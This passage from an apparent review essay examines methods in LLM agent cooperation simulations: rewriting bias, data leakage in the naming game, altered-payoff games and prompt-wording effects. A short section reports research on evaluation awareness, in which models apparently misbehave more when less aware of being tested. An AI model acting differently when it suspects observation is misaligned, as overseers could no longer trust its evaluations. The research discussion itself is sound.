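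### Why ten runs leave the bias open

Pilgrim and colleagues found no significant change in the neutral control, but they do not claim that Claude Sonnet 4.6 has no rewriting bias. Accuracy in the control rose from 38 to 67 per cent, about half the rise in the accuracy market. The uncorrected p-value is 0.039, meaning that if there were no bias, chance would produce a change this consistent about 4 per cent of the time. This would normally count as significant, but the researchers ran twelve tests, which made it more likely that at least one would appear significant by chance. Their correction multiplies this p-value by three, to 0.117.

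The correction is a reasonable safeguard against false alarms, but it does not change the observed rise in accuracy. The reported test statistic also implies that accuracy rose in seven or eight of the ten runs. Most likely, the model is biased towards prompts that ask for more careful work, and ten runs were too few to establish this alongside eleven other tests. Further neutral runs with a single planned test would not need this correction.

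A few rewrites were enough to produce this change. The market experiment replaced two of its twenty prompts each round, so the average prompt gained a tenth of a rewrite per round, or about 2.4 over the whole run. In the Donor Game, where half the agents are new in each generation, the average strategy goes through about 4.5 rewrites in ten generations. If a bias of similar strength affected generosity there, it would have nearly twice as many rewrites in which to build up. We can't infer from the market experiment whether such a bias exists, because it used a different model, a different request and text about arithmetic.

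### How texts drift when nothing selects them

Experiments on repeated rewriting show such a bias more directly. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite a text and passed the result to a fresh copy of the same model, 50 times in a row. They tested six models on 20 starting texts, with instructions to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. At every step they measured the text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity.

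Texts that started far apart often became more alike. The researchers describe this as movement towards an attractor, and they estimate its position by fitting a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its initial one:

final = I + s × initial

If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to the value I / (1 − s), wherever the text started. The strength of the attraction is 1 − s, so it is greatest when the starting point makes no difference.

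The same method would work for donations. Suppose that strategies starting at 20 per cent end at 50 after many rewrites, and strategies starting at 80 end at 62. Then s is 0.2, I is 46 and the attractor lies at 57.5 per cent. Even without selection, rewriting by this model would make a stingy population more generous and a generous population stingier. A neutral control should therefore start from the same strategies as the experiment. If selection then changes the population's strategies, the effect of rewriting will change too, which is another reason not to subtract the control's result from the experiment's.

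Perez and colleagues found stronger attraction when the instruction left the model more freedom, with the strongest effect when the model continued a text and the weakest when it rephrased one. Vallinder and Hughes's request to modify the advice and Pilgrim and colleagues' request for variation both leave a good deal of freedom, which is a reason to expect some drift in both experiments. In Perez and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, whereas Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4o mini lengthened them. Results from a single rewrite could also be misleading. In one comparison, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but Llama's text was much less toxic after nine steps.

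These models are now old, but newer work finds the same kind of convergence in computer programs. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reports chains of program rewriting without selection, using seven models, 50 versions of the prompt and 30 repetitions. The programs converged on a narrow range of structures. In an evolution experiment, such convergence would push the average in one direction and remove the variation that selection needs.

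Removing payoffs does not always remove selection. Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, arranged ten agents in networks and let them pass stories to their neighbours for ten generations. The stories became more alike within each generation and less like those of the first. No agent earned anything or dropped out, and Pilgrim and colleagues compare the study to their neutral control. But agents were instructed by default to pick the two stories they preferred and combine them. A story could therefore spread because agents preferred it, which is a form of selection. In a stricter control, the two stories would be chosen at random.

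### Imitation without copying

Some simulations never replace agents and instead let them learn from more successful peers. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a common-pool resource game in which agents fish from a shared stock that regrows after each round. The stock collapses if they take too much, and an agent that takes too little starves. The agents do not know how effort translates into payoffs and have to infer it from their own and others' outcomes. Gupta and colleagues hid this relationship partly to make it harder for models to retrieve a familiar solution from their training.

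They first tested the game with simple programmed agents. Each agent i compares itself with a random peer k and copies the peer's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−δ(Pₖ − Pᵢ)))

where P is an agent's recent payoff and δ sets the strength of selection. When the payoffs are equal the probability is one half, and it rises as the peer does better. Small random changes to the copied strategy supply variation. They have no preferred direction, so a steady trend would have to come from selection or chance.

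Instead of using this rule, the language-model agents read short summaries of what some peers had done and earned, then decided how to act and which norm to propose to the group. Any imitation took place inside the model's reasoning, where the experimenters could not separate it from the model's own inclinations. These inclinations clearly differed between models. GPT-4o hardly changed its target for fishing effort, whereas DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its target early and cautiously raised it after round 40.

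Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the design to see which mattered, with ten runs per condition and a limit of 50 rounds. Groups that could neither learn from peers nor vote on a shared norm survived for 16.2 rounds on average. Groups that could only learn from peers survived for 17.6, and groups that could only vote survived for 27.1. Most of the improvement in survival seems to come from voting, so the experiment is weak evidence that imitation of successful peers produces cooperation among language-model agents. A neutral control for this kind of learning could attach the reported payoffs to the wrong peers. The agents would read equally long summaries but could no longer use the payoffs to identify which peers had succeeded.

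*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the copying outside the language model. It simulates users who each choose a language model and a general attitude for their agent, and who copy more successful users by the same kind of rule. Each choice also has a 0.25 per cent chance of switching to an alternative picked uniformly at random. The language models rewrite nothing at this stage, so there is no rewriting bias. Without selection, the switching rule would make every option equally common in the long run, which is the neutral expectation.

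### Inheritance without rewriting

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated hunter-gatherer society in which children inherit their parents' moral type exactly. Agents running mainly on GPT-5 mini gather plants, hunt, share food, fight and reproduce. Selfish agents care only about themselves, kin-focused agents about their family, reciprocal agents about those who share their concern for others, and universal agents about everyone. A run starts with two agents of each type. Because no model rewrites the types, their frequencies can change only through selection or chance.

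Chance is a serious alternative explanation for which types survive, because each type starts with two founders. The study has 20 runs, eight in a baseline setting and four in each of three variations. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members at step 80.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
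| Scarce resources | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

If the types were mere labels, each would survive in 8.5 of the 20 runs on average, given the total number of survivals. A particular type would have about a 3 per cent chance of surviving in four or fewer. This is moderate evidence that selfish agents did worse than chance, as evolutionary theory gave Zhou and colleagues reason to expect. The order of the other three types is much less certain, and so are the differences between settings, which had only four runs each. A neutral control would give all agents the same moral instructions and use the four labels only for counting, which would show directly how often a type dies out by chance.

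The rules also put selfish agents at a disadvantage from the start. Newborns have very little health and usually need food from their parents, but selfish agents are defined as not caring for offspring. Although there is no rewriting, the model's habits still affect the results through the way it plays each type. Zhou and colleagues repeated the baseline with two other models and found kin-focused agents most successful each time. This supports the baseline result, but they mainly conclude in favour of universal and reciprocal agents, and that conclusion relies on the other three settings, which they did not repeat with the other models.

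### Which rules resemble real replacement

Generation boundaries in the Donor Game represent moments when users or providers replace agents that do badly. The rules above correspond to different parts of this process.

| Study | What passes on | Nearest counterpart in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Advice and scores from several survivors, modified by each newcomer | An agent that writes its own instructions from records of successful agents |
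| Pilgrim and colleagues | One successful prompt, rewritten by a model | A company that tries variants of a prompt and keeps those that pay |
| Perez and colleagues | Stories, combined or changed by a model | Text that passes through several models without a check on results |
| Gupta and colleagues | News of peers' results, and a norm chosen by vote | Agents with memory that adjust while they work |
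| Zhou and colleagues | A fixed moral type, copied exactly | More copies of an agent whose prompt stays the same |
| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | A choice of model and attitude | Users who switch to what works for others |

Pilgrim and colleagues' rule comes closest to how a company might replace prompts. They describe it as a simple picture of people who try different prompts, drop the failures and copy the successes. Its least realistic part is the blind rewriting, because a developer who edits a prompt usually knows what it is for and has seen where it failed. An automatic prompt optimiser with a stated goal usually has the same information. Changes based on this information should favour success before any selection takes place. In deployment, a neutral control would therefore have to separate selection from deliberate improvement as well as from the model's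 habits of rewriting.

The imitation rule in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* is more realistic for the choice of model, because users can switch models but can't rewrite them. The rule leaves out new models, which providers create through further training. Any bias in what passes from one version to the next arises during that training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to this stage to track traits that change even though the training does not target them.

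None of these simulations replaces the model while keeping the stored prompts, as happens when a provider updates the model behind an existing agent. The new model starts from texts the old model wrote but may change them differently, just as some models in the telephone game shortened texts that others lengthened. A neutral control run with the old model would then no longer apply to the population, and the experimenter would have to repeat it with the new one.

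## Do agents form conventions or recall the textbook?

A neutral control can show that selection, rather than a habit of rewriting, changed a population's behavior, but not whether the agents worked out what to do during the game or already knew it from textbooks and papers in their training data. Researchers call it data leakage when a model's training data contain the material or findings it is later tested on.

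The most detailed dispute about leakage concerns the convention experiment in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), which found that groups of agents settled on a shared word without anyone coordinating them. Lee and colleagues took this experiment as evidence about AI agents, while Wu and colleagues took it as encouragement for simulating people. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the agents may only have been reproducing material about such games from their training data.

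### How the naming game works

The naming game began as a mathematical model in which simple programmed agents try to agree on a name for an object. Each agent keeps a list of words. At each step, the program picks a speaker and a hearer at random, and the speaker says a word from its list, or makes one up if the list is empty. If the hearer already has the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds the word to its list. The agents hold many different words at first, but the deletions eventually leave every agent with the same one.

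Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced the programmed agents with language models. Their standard group has 24 agents, and the game runs as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, ten letters to choose from and a log of its last five rounds, with its own choices, its partners' choices and the points it earned. The program shuffles the letters every time.
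3. Each agent picks a letter without knowing the other's choice.
4. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match, and both lose 50 if they differ.
5. The program adds the result to both logs and picks another pair.

The prompt describes a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2, and the agent must say which letter Player 1 should pick. The prompt doesn't mention a group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) studies larger populations, but its prompt doesn't mention a group either. Agents therefore have a reason to match their current partner but none to seek agreement across the group.

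### Agreement, bias and committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested groups of agents with four models: the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups agreed on one letter with every model, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so by the fifteenth round of play across the population.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, which is unsurprising when single agents already prefer a letter. Groups of Llama 3 agents with the whole alphabet available always settled on A, which single agents overwhelmingly chose before they had any history. But groups could also favour a letter that their members did not favour individually. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias and tested it most closely with two letters, Q and M.

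| Model | Single agents choosing M at the start | Groups agreeing on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Llama 3 groups settled on M rather than Q in all 40 runs, although single agents chose M slightly less than half the time. A small, undetected initial preference cannot explain this, because it would have favoured Q. The evidence for Claude is weaker. Its groups split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time. The bias also depends on the letters. When Llama 3 groups chose between F and J, F won 24 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would produce a split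 at least that uneven 27 per cent of the time.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to an agent's third round. In the second round, regardless of the letter, agents nearly always repeated their choice after a match and nearly always switched to their partner's letter after a mismatch. In the third, they began to treat the letters differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M, without matching either time, chose M 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Across all histories, the share of agents choosing M rose from 49 per cent in the second round to 56 per cent in the third. Agents then met M more often, which reinforced the bias.

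The last two columns of the table come from a separate experiment, in which every group started in full agreement and every agent's log contained only the established letter. The experimenters then had some agents play the other letter in every round. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the rest of the group switched. A single committed agent among 48 could turn a Llama 3 group from Q to M, but turning it from M to Q took six. Llama 2 groups kept M until 16 of the 24 agents, a majority, were committed to Q. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q for M with no committed agents. Each result comes from ten runs, or three for Llama 3.

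### Whether the memory rule makes agreement trivial

Barrie and Törnberg first object to how the simulation handles memory. In the classical game, two agents that match delete all their other words, which makes them more likely to use the same word again. Barrie and Törnberg point to a line of the simulation code that they say applies this rule to the language models too. If it does, they argue, it is trivial that agents keep picking a word that has worked.

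In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the rule as part of the standard game and say that agreement within a pair doesn't guarantee agreement across a group. If different pairs settle on different words and stick to them, the group stays divided.

The original paper describes the deletion rule only for the classical model and says that the language models receive a log of recent rounds. The recorded choices fit that description. Agents repeated a successful letter 99.4 per cent of the time, but they would have done so 100 per cent of the time if a rule had removed all the other letters.

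The objection still has some force against the main result. Programmed agents with no prior knowledge also reach agreement under the classical rules, and their success rate over time looks much like that of the language models. Agreement alone is therefore little evidence about language models. However, the deletion rule can't explain the collective bias toward M over Q, because it treats all letters alike.

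### Asking models what they recognise

The second objection is that the agents may recognise the game. An agent that works out a convention from experience could make exactly the same choices as one that identifies a coordination game and plays the textbook solution. Barrie and Törnberg call these two cases "observationally equivalent" and say the problem affects any simulation in which language models reproduce a known result about human groups.

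To find out what models recognise, Barrie and Törnberg gave the rules of the game to 14 models and collected ten answers from each. The prompt asked whether the set-up resembled a known model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and they checked the grades by hand.

- Known theory: most models identified a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice. The sample answer from GPT-4.1 did not name the naming game itself.
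- Best move: most models said that a player should repeat a choice that had worked.
- Convergence: models did worse on this question, but many still predicted that play would settle on a single choice.

The answers about the best move are weak evidence of leakage. The prompt states that matching earns 100 points and mismatching loses 50, so someone who had never heard of game theory would probably repeat a successful choice too. The question about convergence is leading because it presupposes that the game converges. The 14 models include only one of the four that Flint Ashery and colleagues used, Llama 3, and a later version of another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

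### How well the reply answers the objection

Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models had described a game between two players. GPT-4.1's prediction of "global" convergence referred to both players sticking with their first successful choice. The researchers then repeated the test with a new final question asking whether the model was playing against a single player or a whole population. They asked each model five times, and every model answered "a single player" each time.

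This makes it unlikely that the agents were reproducing a known account of how conventions spread through a population. They could still have been applying textbook advice for two-player games, and 24 agents following the same advice might reach group-wide agreement without any of them aiming for it.

The second point in the reply concerns that possibility. If agents locked in to their first success, different pairs would lock in to different letters and the group would never agree. Counting the players of each letter strengthens the argument. Suppose that agents repeat their letter after a match and adopt their partner's letter after a mismatch. When an agent about to play Q meets one about to play M, the two swap letters, and after a match neither agent changes. The number of players of each letter therefore stays the same, and a divided group would stay divided forever. Llama 3.1 agents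 followed these two rules almost perfectly in their second round, so the agreement must have come from the times they broke the rules.

A more sophisticated rule, such as playing the letter that appears most often in the log, could produce agreement. Game theorists have studied such rules, and a model may have learned about them. But this rule also treats the letters alike, so it would lead some groups to Q and others to M. It cannot explain why M won 40 times out of 40. Models may have picked up preferences between letters in training, but that is different from having learned the outcome of the naming game.

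Third, committed minorities succeeded in replacing the established letter. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that agents following the best strategy would have kept it. The payoffs support this for Claude. When 5 of 24 agents are committed, an ordinary agent initially meets one of them in about 22 per cent of its rounds. Keeping the old letter then earns an average of 67 points per round, while switching loses 17, yet the Claude groups switched. The Llama 2 result is less of a problem for Barrie and Törnberg, because switching starts to earn more than keeping the old letter when half of an agent's partners use the new one, and Llama 2 groups tipped with 11 and 16 committed agents out of 24.

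The reply also claims that the tipping points match those in human experiments, which goes too far. In the best-known laboratory study, groups of people tipped when about 25 per cent were committed. The language-model groups tipped at from zero to 67 per cent, and only Claude's 21 per cent comes close.

The fourth point is the best answer to Barrie and Törnberg. Llama 3.1 groups gave up Q although every agent's log contained only successes with it. Under all the theory the models had recited in the recognition test, an agent should repeat a successful choice, so recalling that theory cannot have caused the switch. Agents in the original supplement also sometimes accepted a loss to hurt their partner, as if it were an opponent. This supports the same conclusion, since such behavior makes no sense in a game where both players always receive the same number of points.

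These points rebut the claim that the models were executing a known solution. They don't show that the groups behaved like people, and the fourth suggests that they didn't, because people have little reason to abandon a convention that works every time.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also note that a model can recognise a game and still respond only to its prompt. Barrie and Törnberg tested the models outside the game, so their test cannot show whether recognition affects play. Researchers could investigate this by checking whether models that recognise a game play it differently from models that don't.

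### A third explanation for quick agreement

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve small open-weight models through five classic games and separately asked each model to name the game from its instructions. A model's ability to name the game did not predict any of the behaviour measured. With only twelve models, the study could have missed a moderate connection, but the result is a reason not to assume that recognising a game explains how a model plays it.

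The same study included a naming game with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five rounds. Ten of the twelve models formed conventions. Six did so within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could detect agreement. Full records survived for five of these six, and in each of them both agents chose the first name in the list in all of the first twenty interactions. Agents choosing at random would match about one time in ten. Bin Tareaf at first concluded that the models were retrieving a convention instead of forming one.

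A simpler explanation was that every agent had seen the names in the same order, and that the program recorded the first name whenever it could not read an agent's answer. Bin Tareaf therefore gave each agent its own shuffled list and replaced unreadable answers with random names. The five fast models now needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree. Seven of the eight models in this test still agreed in every run, while the eighth agreed in two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before.

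Shuffling the lists slowed the groups down, but the five fast models still settled on the same name. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents started with a shared preference for particular names and then negotiated to reach agreement. Copies of one model can therefore agree quickly because they share preferences, even if the model was never trained on text about the naming game. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their letters from the start and checked for such preferences, so this finding doesn't overturn their result, but it shows that fast agreement alone isn't evidence of either recall or negotiation.

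Removing the payoffs that identify a coordination game also weakens the link to the textbook. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) describes a naming game in which 24 GPT-4o agents received no stated reward for matching. One label still came to dominate. The agents can't have worked out the best move from a table of points, but they could still have recognised the task as an exercise in agreeing on names.

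### Changing the right answer

Many games used in cooperation research have a known solution or a famous human result, so leakage from training data is harder to dismiss than in the naming game. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a coordination game partly for this reason. When they informally tried the ultimatum game in early 2024 and asked models how they had decided, most said they had relied on the existing literature.

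In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum with a responder. If the responder refuses, both normally get nothing. The responder therefore gets more money by accepting any offer above zero, but people often refuse offers of less than about a third of the sum. A model that refuses a low offer might have a sense of fairness, or it might be repeating this well-known finding.

Bin Tareaf separated recall from calculation by changing the payoffs. In the altered version, the responder receives 40 of the 100 points for refusing, so it should refuse every offer below 40. A model that repeats the human result would still accept offers of 33 or 37. In both versions, responders faced nine fixed offers between 10 and 50 points, with twenty games for each.

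Only one of the twelve models, R1-Distill, put its cut-off where the new payoff required. It was also the only model in the study with special training in step-by-step reasoning. It refused offers from 10 to 37 points in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two models moved their cut-off in the right direction but misplaced it, and two moved it the wrong way. Three had no clear cut-off in the altered game, and one of these accepted every offer, including offers of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

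The result for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B looks most like recall. It had no cut-off in the standard game. In the altered game it refused offers up to 30, which is roughly the threshold people use, and accepted 33 and 37, although accepting them loses it 7 and 3 points. It behaved similarly in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Bin Tareaf had altered to make cooperation the better choice in every round. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds, then defected in 32 per cent of the final rounds. Players often defect at the end of a standard Prisoner's Dilemma because nobody can retaliate afterwards, but in the altered version defection only loses points. Three of ten models still defected in the last round.

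In an altered version of the naming game, agents earned points for choosing different names. Bin Tareaf reports that this did not reverse the formation of conventions and takes that as evidence that the result is robust. But if agents kept agreeing when disagreeing earned points, they were following a habit and ignoring the payoffs, which would support Barrie and Törnberg.

Even so, the models were not simply reproducing published results. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, none of the twelve cooperated at a rate within the human range of 20 to 50 per cent. Bin Tareaf also ran a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot that benefits everyone. People typically start by paying in about half of what they have and then contribute less and less. Eight of eleven models matched the human starting point, but none matched the final contributions, and only one showed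 the decline, even though the models' training data may well have described it.

The altered games therefore show a mixture of recall, calculation and failure to respond to the payoffs. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the proportions probably differ in the large models behind most commercial agents. R1-Distill's success suggests that reasoning training helps a model follow the payoffs it actually faces, but one model is weak evidence.

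### Disguised and newly invented games

Researchers more often keep the payoffs and disguise the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls cooperation "blue" and defection "yellow", never mentions prisoners or crimes, and has agents play 100 rounds. It keeps the familiar payoffs of 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for a player who exploits the other, who gets 0. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that such relabelling works, because a model can still recognise the game's structure.

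*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) uses a deeper disguise, turning noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) into a game about numbers. The numbers 1 to 9 can fill a three-by-three grid so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. Taking three squares in a line is then the same as collecting three numbers that add up to 15, but a player who sees only the numbers has no board to recognise. Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The researchers also counted how often summaries of a model's reasoning named the original game. This count gives a minimum for recognition, since a model may recognise the game without naming it. The disguise was meant to help show whether models make mistakes because they remember familiar positions imperfectly or because they reason poorly about the current one.

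*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) replaces the meaningful words in game descriptions with random strings, which hides each game's name and theme but keeps its logic. It then compares each model's performance on the original and altered descriptions.

Results from disguised games are hard to interpret. If a model plays the same way in both versions, it may not have relied on recall, or it may have recognized the game despite the disguise. Counting how often the model names the game helps distinguish these explanations. If it plays differently, it may have been unable to use what it remembered, or the random strings may have made the rules harder to follow. Separating these requires testing an unfamiliar game in the same kind of disguise, to measure how much the disguise itself impairs play. Altering the payoffs avoids both problems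 because recall and calculation then lead to different choices.

The most thorough solution would be a game that no model has seen. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes that researchers search large public collections of training text for a new game's payoffs and names before they test any model on it. They would have to commit to the search result in advance, or anyone who disliked the outcome could later blame it on undiscovered leakage. Companies rarely publish their full training data, so the search can reduce the doubt but not remove it. Barrie and Törnberg argue that a completely new game would also lack human results for comparison, so researchers would first have to show that it captures some behaviour worth studying.

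### When agents guess the experiment

A model may also recognise an experiment's purpose and produce the result the experimenter seems to want, a problem psychologists know from human participants. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, tested how often this could happen in simulations with language models. PIMMUR stands for their six requirements for such studies, one of which is that agents should not know the hypothesis.

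In one study, five models were given the agents' instructions from 34 published simulations and asked to infer what each simulation was about. They guessed correctly in 47.6 per cent of cases. GPT-4o and Qwen-3 did best with 53 per cent, and Llama 4 Scout did worst with 38. The convention experiment of Flint Ashery and colleagues was not among the 34, so it is unknown how often its agents would guess correctly what it was about.

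These figures measure how often a model can guess the purpose of an experiment when asked. To see whether guessing the purpose matters, the PIMMUR study repeated an experiment on social balance, a theory associated with the psychologist Fritz Heider. It holds that groups of three tend towards stable patterns, such as three mutual friends or two friends with a common enemy. Agents in the original design read a list of who was friends with whom, but in the new design they had to infer this from a group discussion. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent.

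The new design also gave agents different personalities and made them talk to each other, so the researchers tested the changes separately. Conversation alone made almost no difference. More varied personalities lowered the share of balanced groups by 14 per cent, and hiding the purpose lowered it by 26 per cent. In the original version, agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning, which is direct evidence that recognition influenced their choices. The size of the effect is less certain, because hiding the list of relationships disguises the theory but also removes information that agents need to form balanced groups, which may explain some of the drop.

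This result and Bin Tareaf's are compatible. An agent that recognizes the Prisoner's Dilemma by name has no single strategy to copy, because people and programs have played it in many different ways. Balance theory, by contrast, predicts particular patterns, and an agent that knows the theory can produce them on purpose. Recognition should therefore distort an experiment most when the literature contains one well-known outcome and the agents can easily bring it about.

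### When agents recognise a test

A model that fails to identify a game or its purpose might still detect that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this in six models by training a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to separate evaluation prompts from prompts typical of deployment. At the best layer of every model, the classifier scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of this accuracy may reflect differences in style between the two sets of prompts. A model can also detect an evaluation without changing its behavior.

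Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to say that it was in a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. In the paper's own tests, models very rarely mentioned an evaluation. The paper treats this rate as a minimum for how often they noticed one, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

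None of these experiments involved the Donor Game or the naming game, but both games have features that could reveal that they are tests, such as numbered rounds, abstract points and partners called Player 2. If a model behaves better when a task looks like a test, a cooperation experiment will overestimate how generous it is in ordinary use. Researchers could check this by running the same game with and without Anthropic's kind of intervention and comparing the donations.

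### Why leakage matters less for deployed agents

Barrie and Törnberg end by asking what it would take to believe that language models organise themselves in ways similar to human populations. Leakage is a serious problem for that claim, because a model that imitates human conventions it has read about provides no independent evidence of how people form them.

Flint Ashery and colleagues say they want to know how groups of AI agents behave and don't treat their agents as stand-ins for people. For that purpose, the agents' textbook knowledge is part of what they are studying. Claude agents deployed by a company also have whatever the model learned from reading about coordination games, so if this knowledge helps agents settle on a convention in an experiment, it may help them at work too. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention a human parallel, a study in which economics students were more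 likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts. A researcher who wanted to forecast how economics students behave would need to include the effects of their training.

A deployed agent has the same textbook knowledge as its copy in the laboratory, but it may have no sign of a test. An experimental result that depends on agents suspecting a test could therefore disappear in deployment, even though the model is identical.

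Textbook knowledge carries over to real tasks only if those tasks prompt agents to recall it. The naming game specifies the players, the choices and the exact reward for matching. Two agents that exchange files might face the same problem when each has to choose a date format, but their instructions wouldn't call it a game, and a mismatch might go unnoticed until an import fails hours later. The PIMMUR study hints that recognition is rarer in such settings. The three simulations that met all six of its requirements generally had large environments and many possible actions, which hid their purpose.

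An experimenter could test this by giving agents the same coordination problem in two versions, as a game with points and as part of an office task with the same consequences, and counting how often their reasoning logs mention coordination games in each. If groups agreed equally fast in both versions but mentioned coordination games only in the first, they would not need the cue of a textbook game to form conventions. If they agreed only when the points were visible, the naming game would be a poor guide to how agents behave when they have to discover that they need to coordinate.

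## How far prompt wording moves the result

A language model can respond to the layout of its instructions as well as to their content. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave agents nearly the same instructions as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. Pairs of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the list. Most of the experiments described so far used one main wording, so effects of this size could change their results.

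### One persona in three layouts

The agents played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Ye and colleagues tested four models, with 30 runs per condition, and counted each run as one observation.

Some experiments rearranged the persona, the part of the prompt that describes the agent as a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play. Others kept the persona as a paragraph and changed either the framing of the game or the record of past rounds. The three framings used standard game theory terms, described fairness and exploitation, or described risk and reward. The record was a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The table below shows the largest difference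 in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Form of the record | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

The persona had the largest effect for three of the models, and the form of the record had little effect for most of them. Gemini's difference of 13.8 points is larger than GPT-5.2's significant 6.2, but Gemini's results varied too much between runs for 30 runs to show whether it is sensitive to the wording.

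The framings differ in substance as well as style. The risk version describes cooperation as safer and defection as riskier, although a defector in this game always earns at least 1 point and a cooperator may earn nothing. An agent that relied on this description would have a reason to play differently.

The persona texts also differ slightly. The paragraph mentions staying competitive at the end of a longer sentence, while the list and the table make it a separate instruction. That difference could explain why Gemini's cooperation fell by about 36 points with either the list or the table. But GPT-5.2's cooperation fell by 75.2 points with the list and only 1.2 with the table, and Claude's fell by 77.7 and 14.3, so the layout or the labels in the table must matter too for these two models.

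Another large effect appears only when one compares experiments. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the paragraph persona. The framing experiment used the same paragraph, and there the fairness version raised cooperation by 19.3 points over the standard version, so cooperation under the standard version can't have exceeded 80.7 per cent. Two ordinary descriptions of the same game therefore seem to have produced results at least 17 points apart. One possible reason is that the standard framing tells agents to maximise their total points, while the basic prompt asks for a reasonable action.

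Cooperation under the list also varied widely around its average of 23.0 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 75.2-point drop runs from 62.0 to 88.3, which implies a standard deviation of about 35 points between runs. Most of this variation must come from the list, because the paragraph runs stayed close to 100 per cent. With an average of 23 per cent, the standard deviation would reach its maximum of about 42 points if every pair either always cooperated or never did. Since 35 is close to that maximum, most pairs probably defected nearly throughout, while a few cooperated nearly throughout.

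Part of the effect could also come from the program, which records a defection when it can't read an agent's answer after one retry. A layout that led to more unreadable answers would make the agents look less cooperative. Bin Tareaf's naming game had a similar problem. Counting the unreadable answers for each layout would show whether the problem matters here.

### When agents respond to each other

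Ye and colleagues also had each agent play against four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one, called Tit-for-Tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move. This allowed them to measure whether interaction between language models enlarges the effect of a change in the prompt:

A = S_LLM − S_fixed

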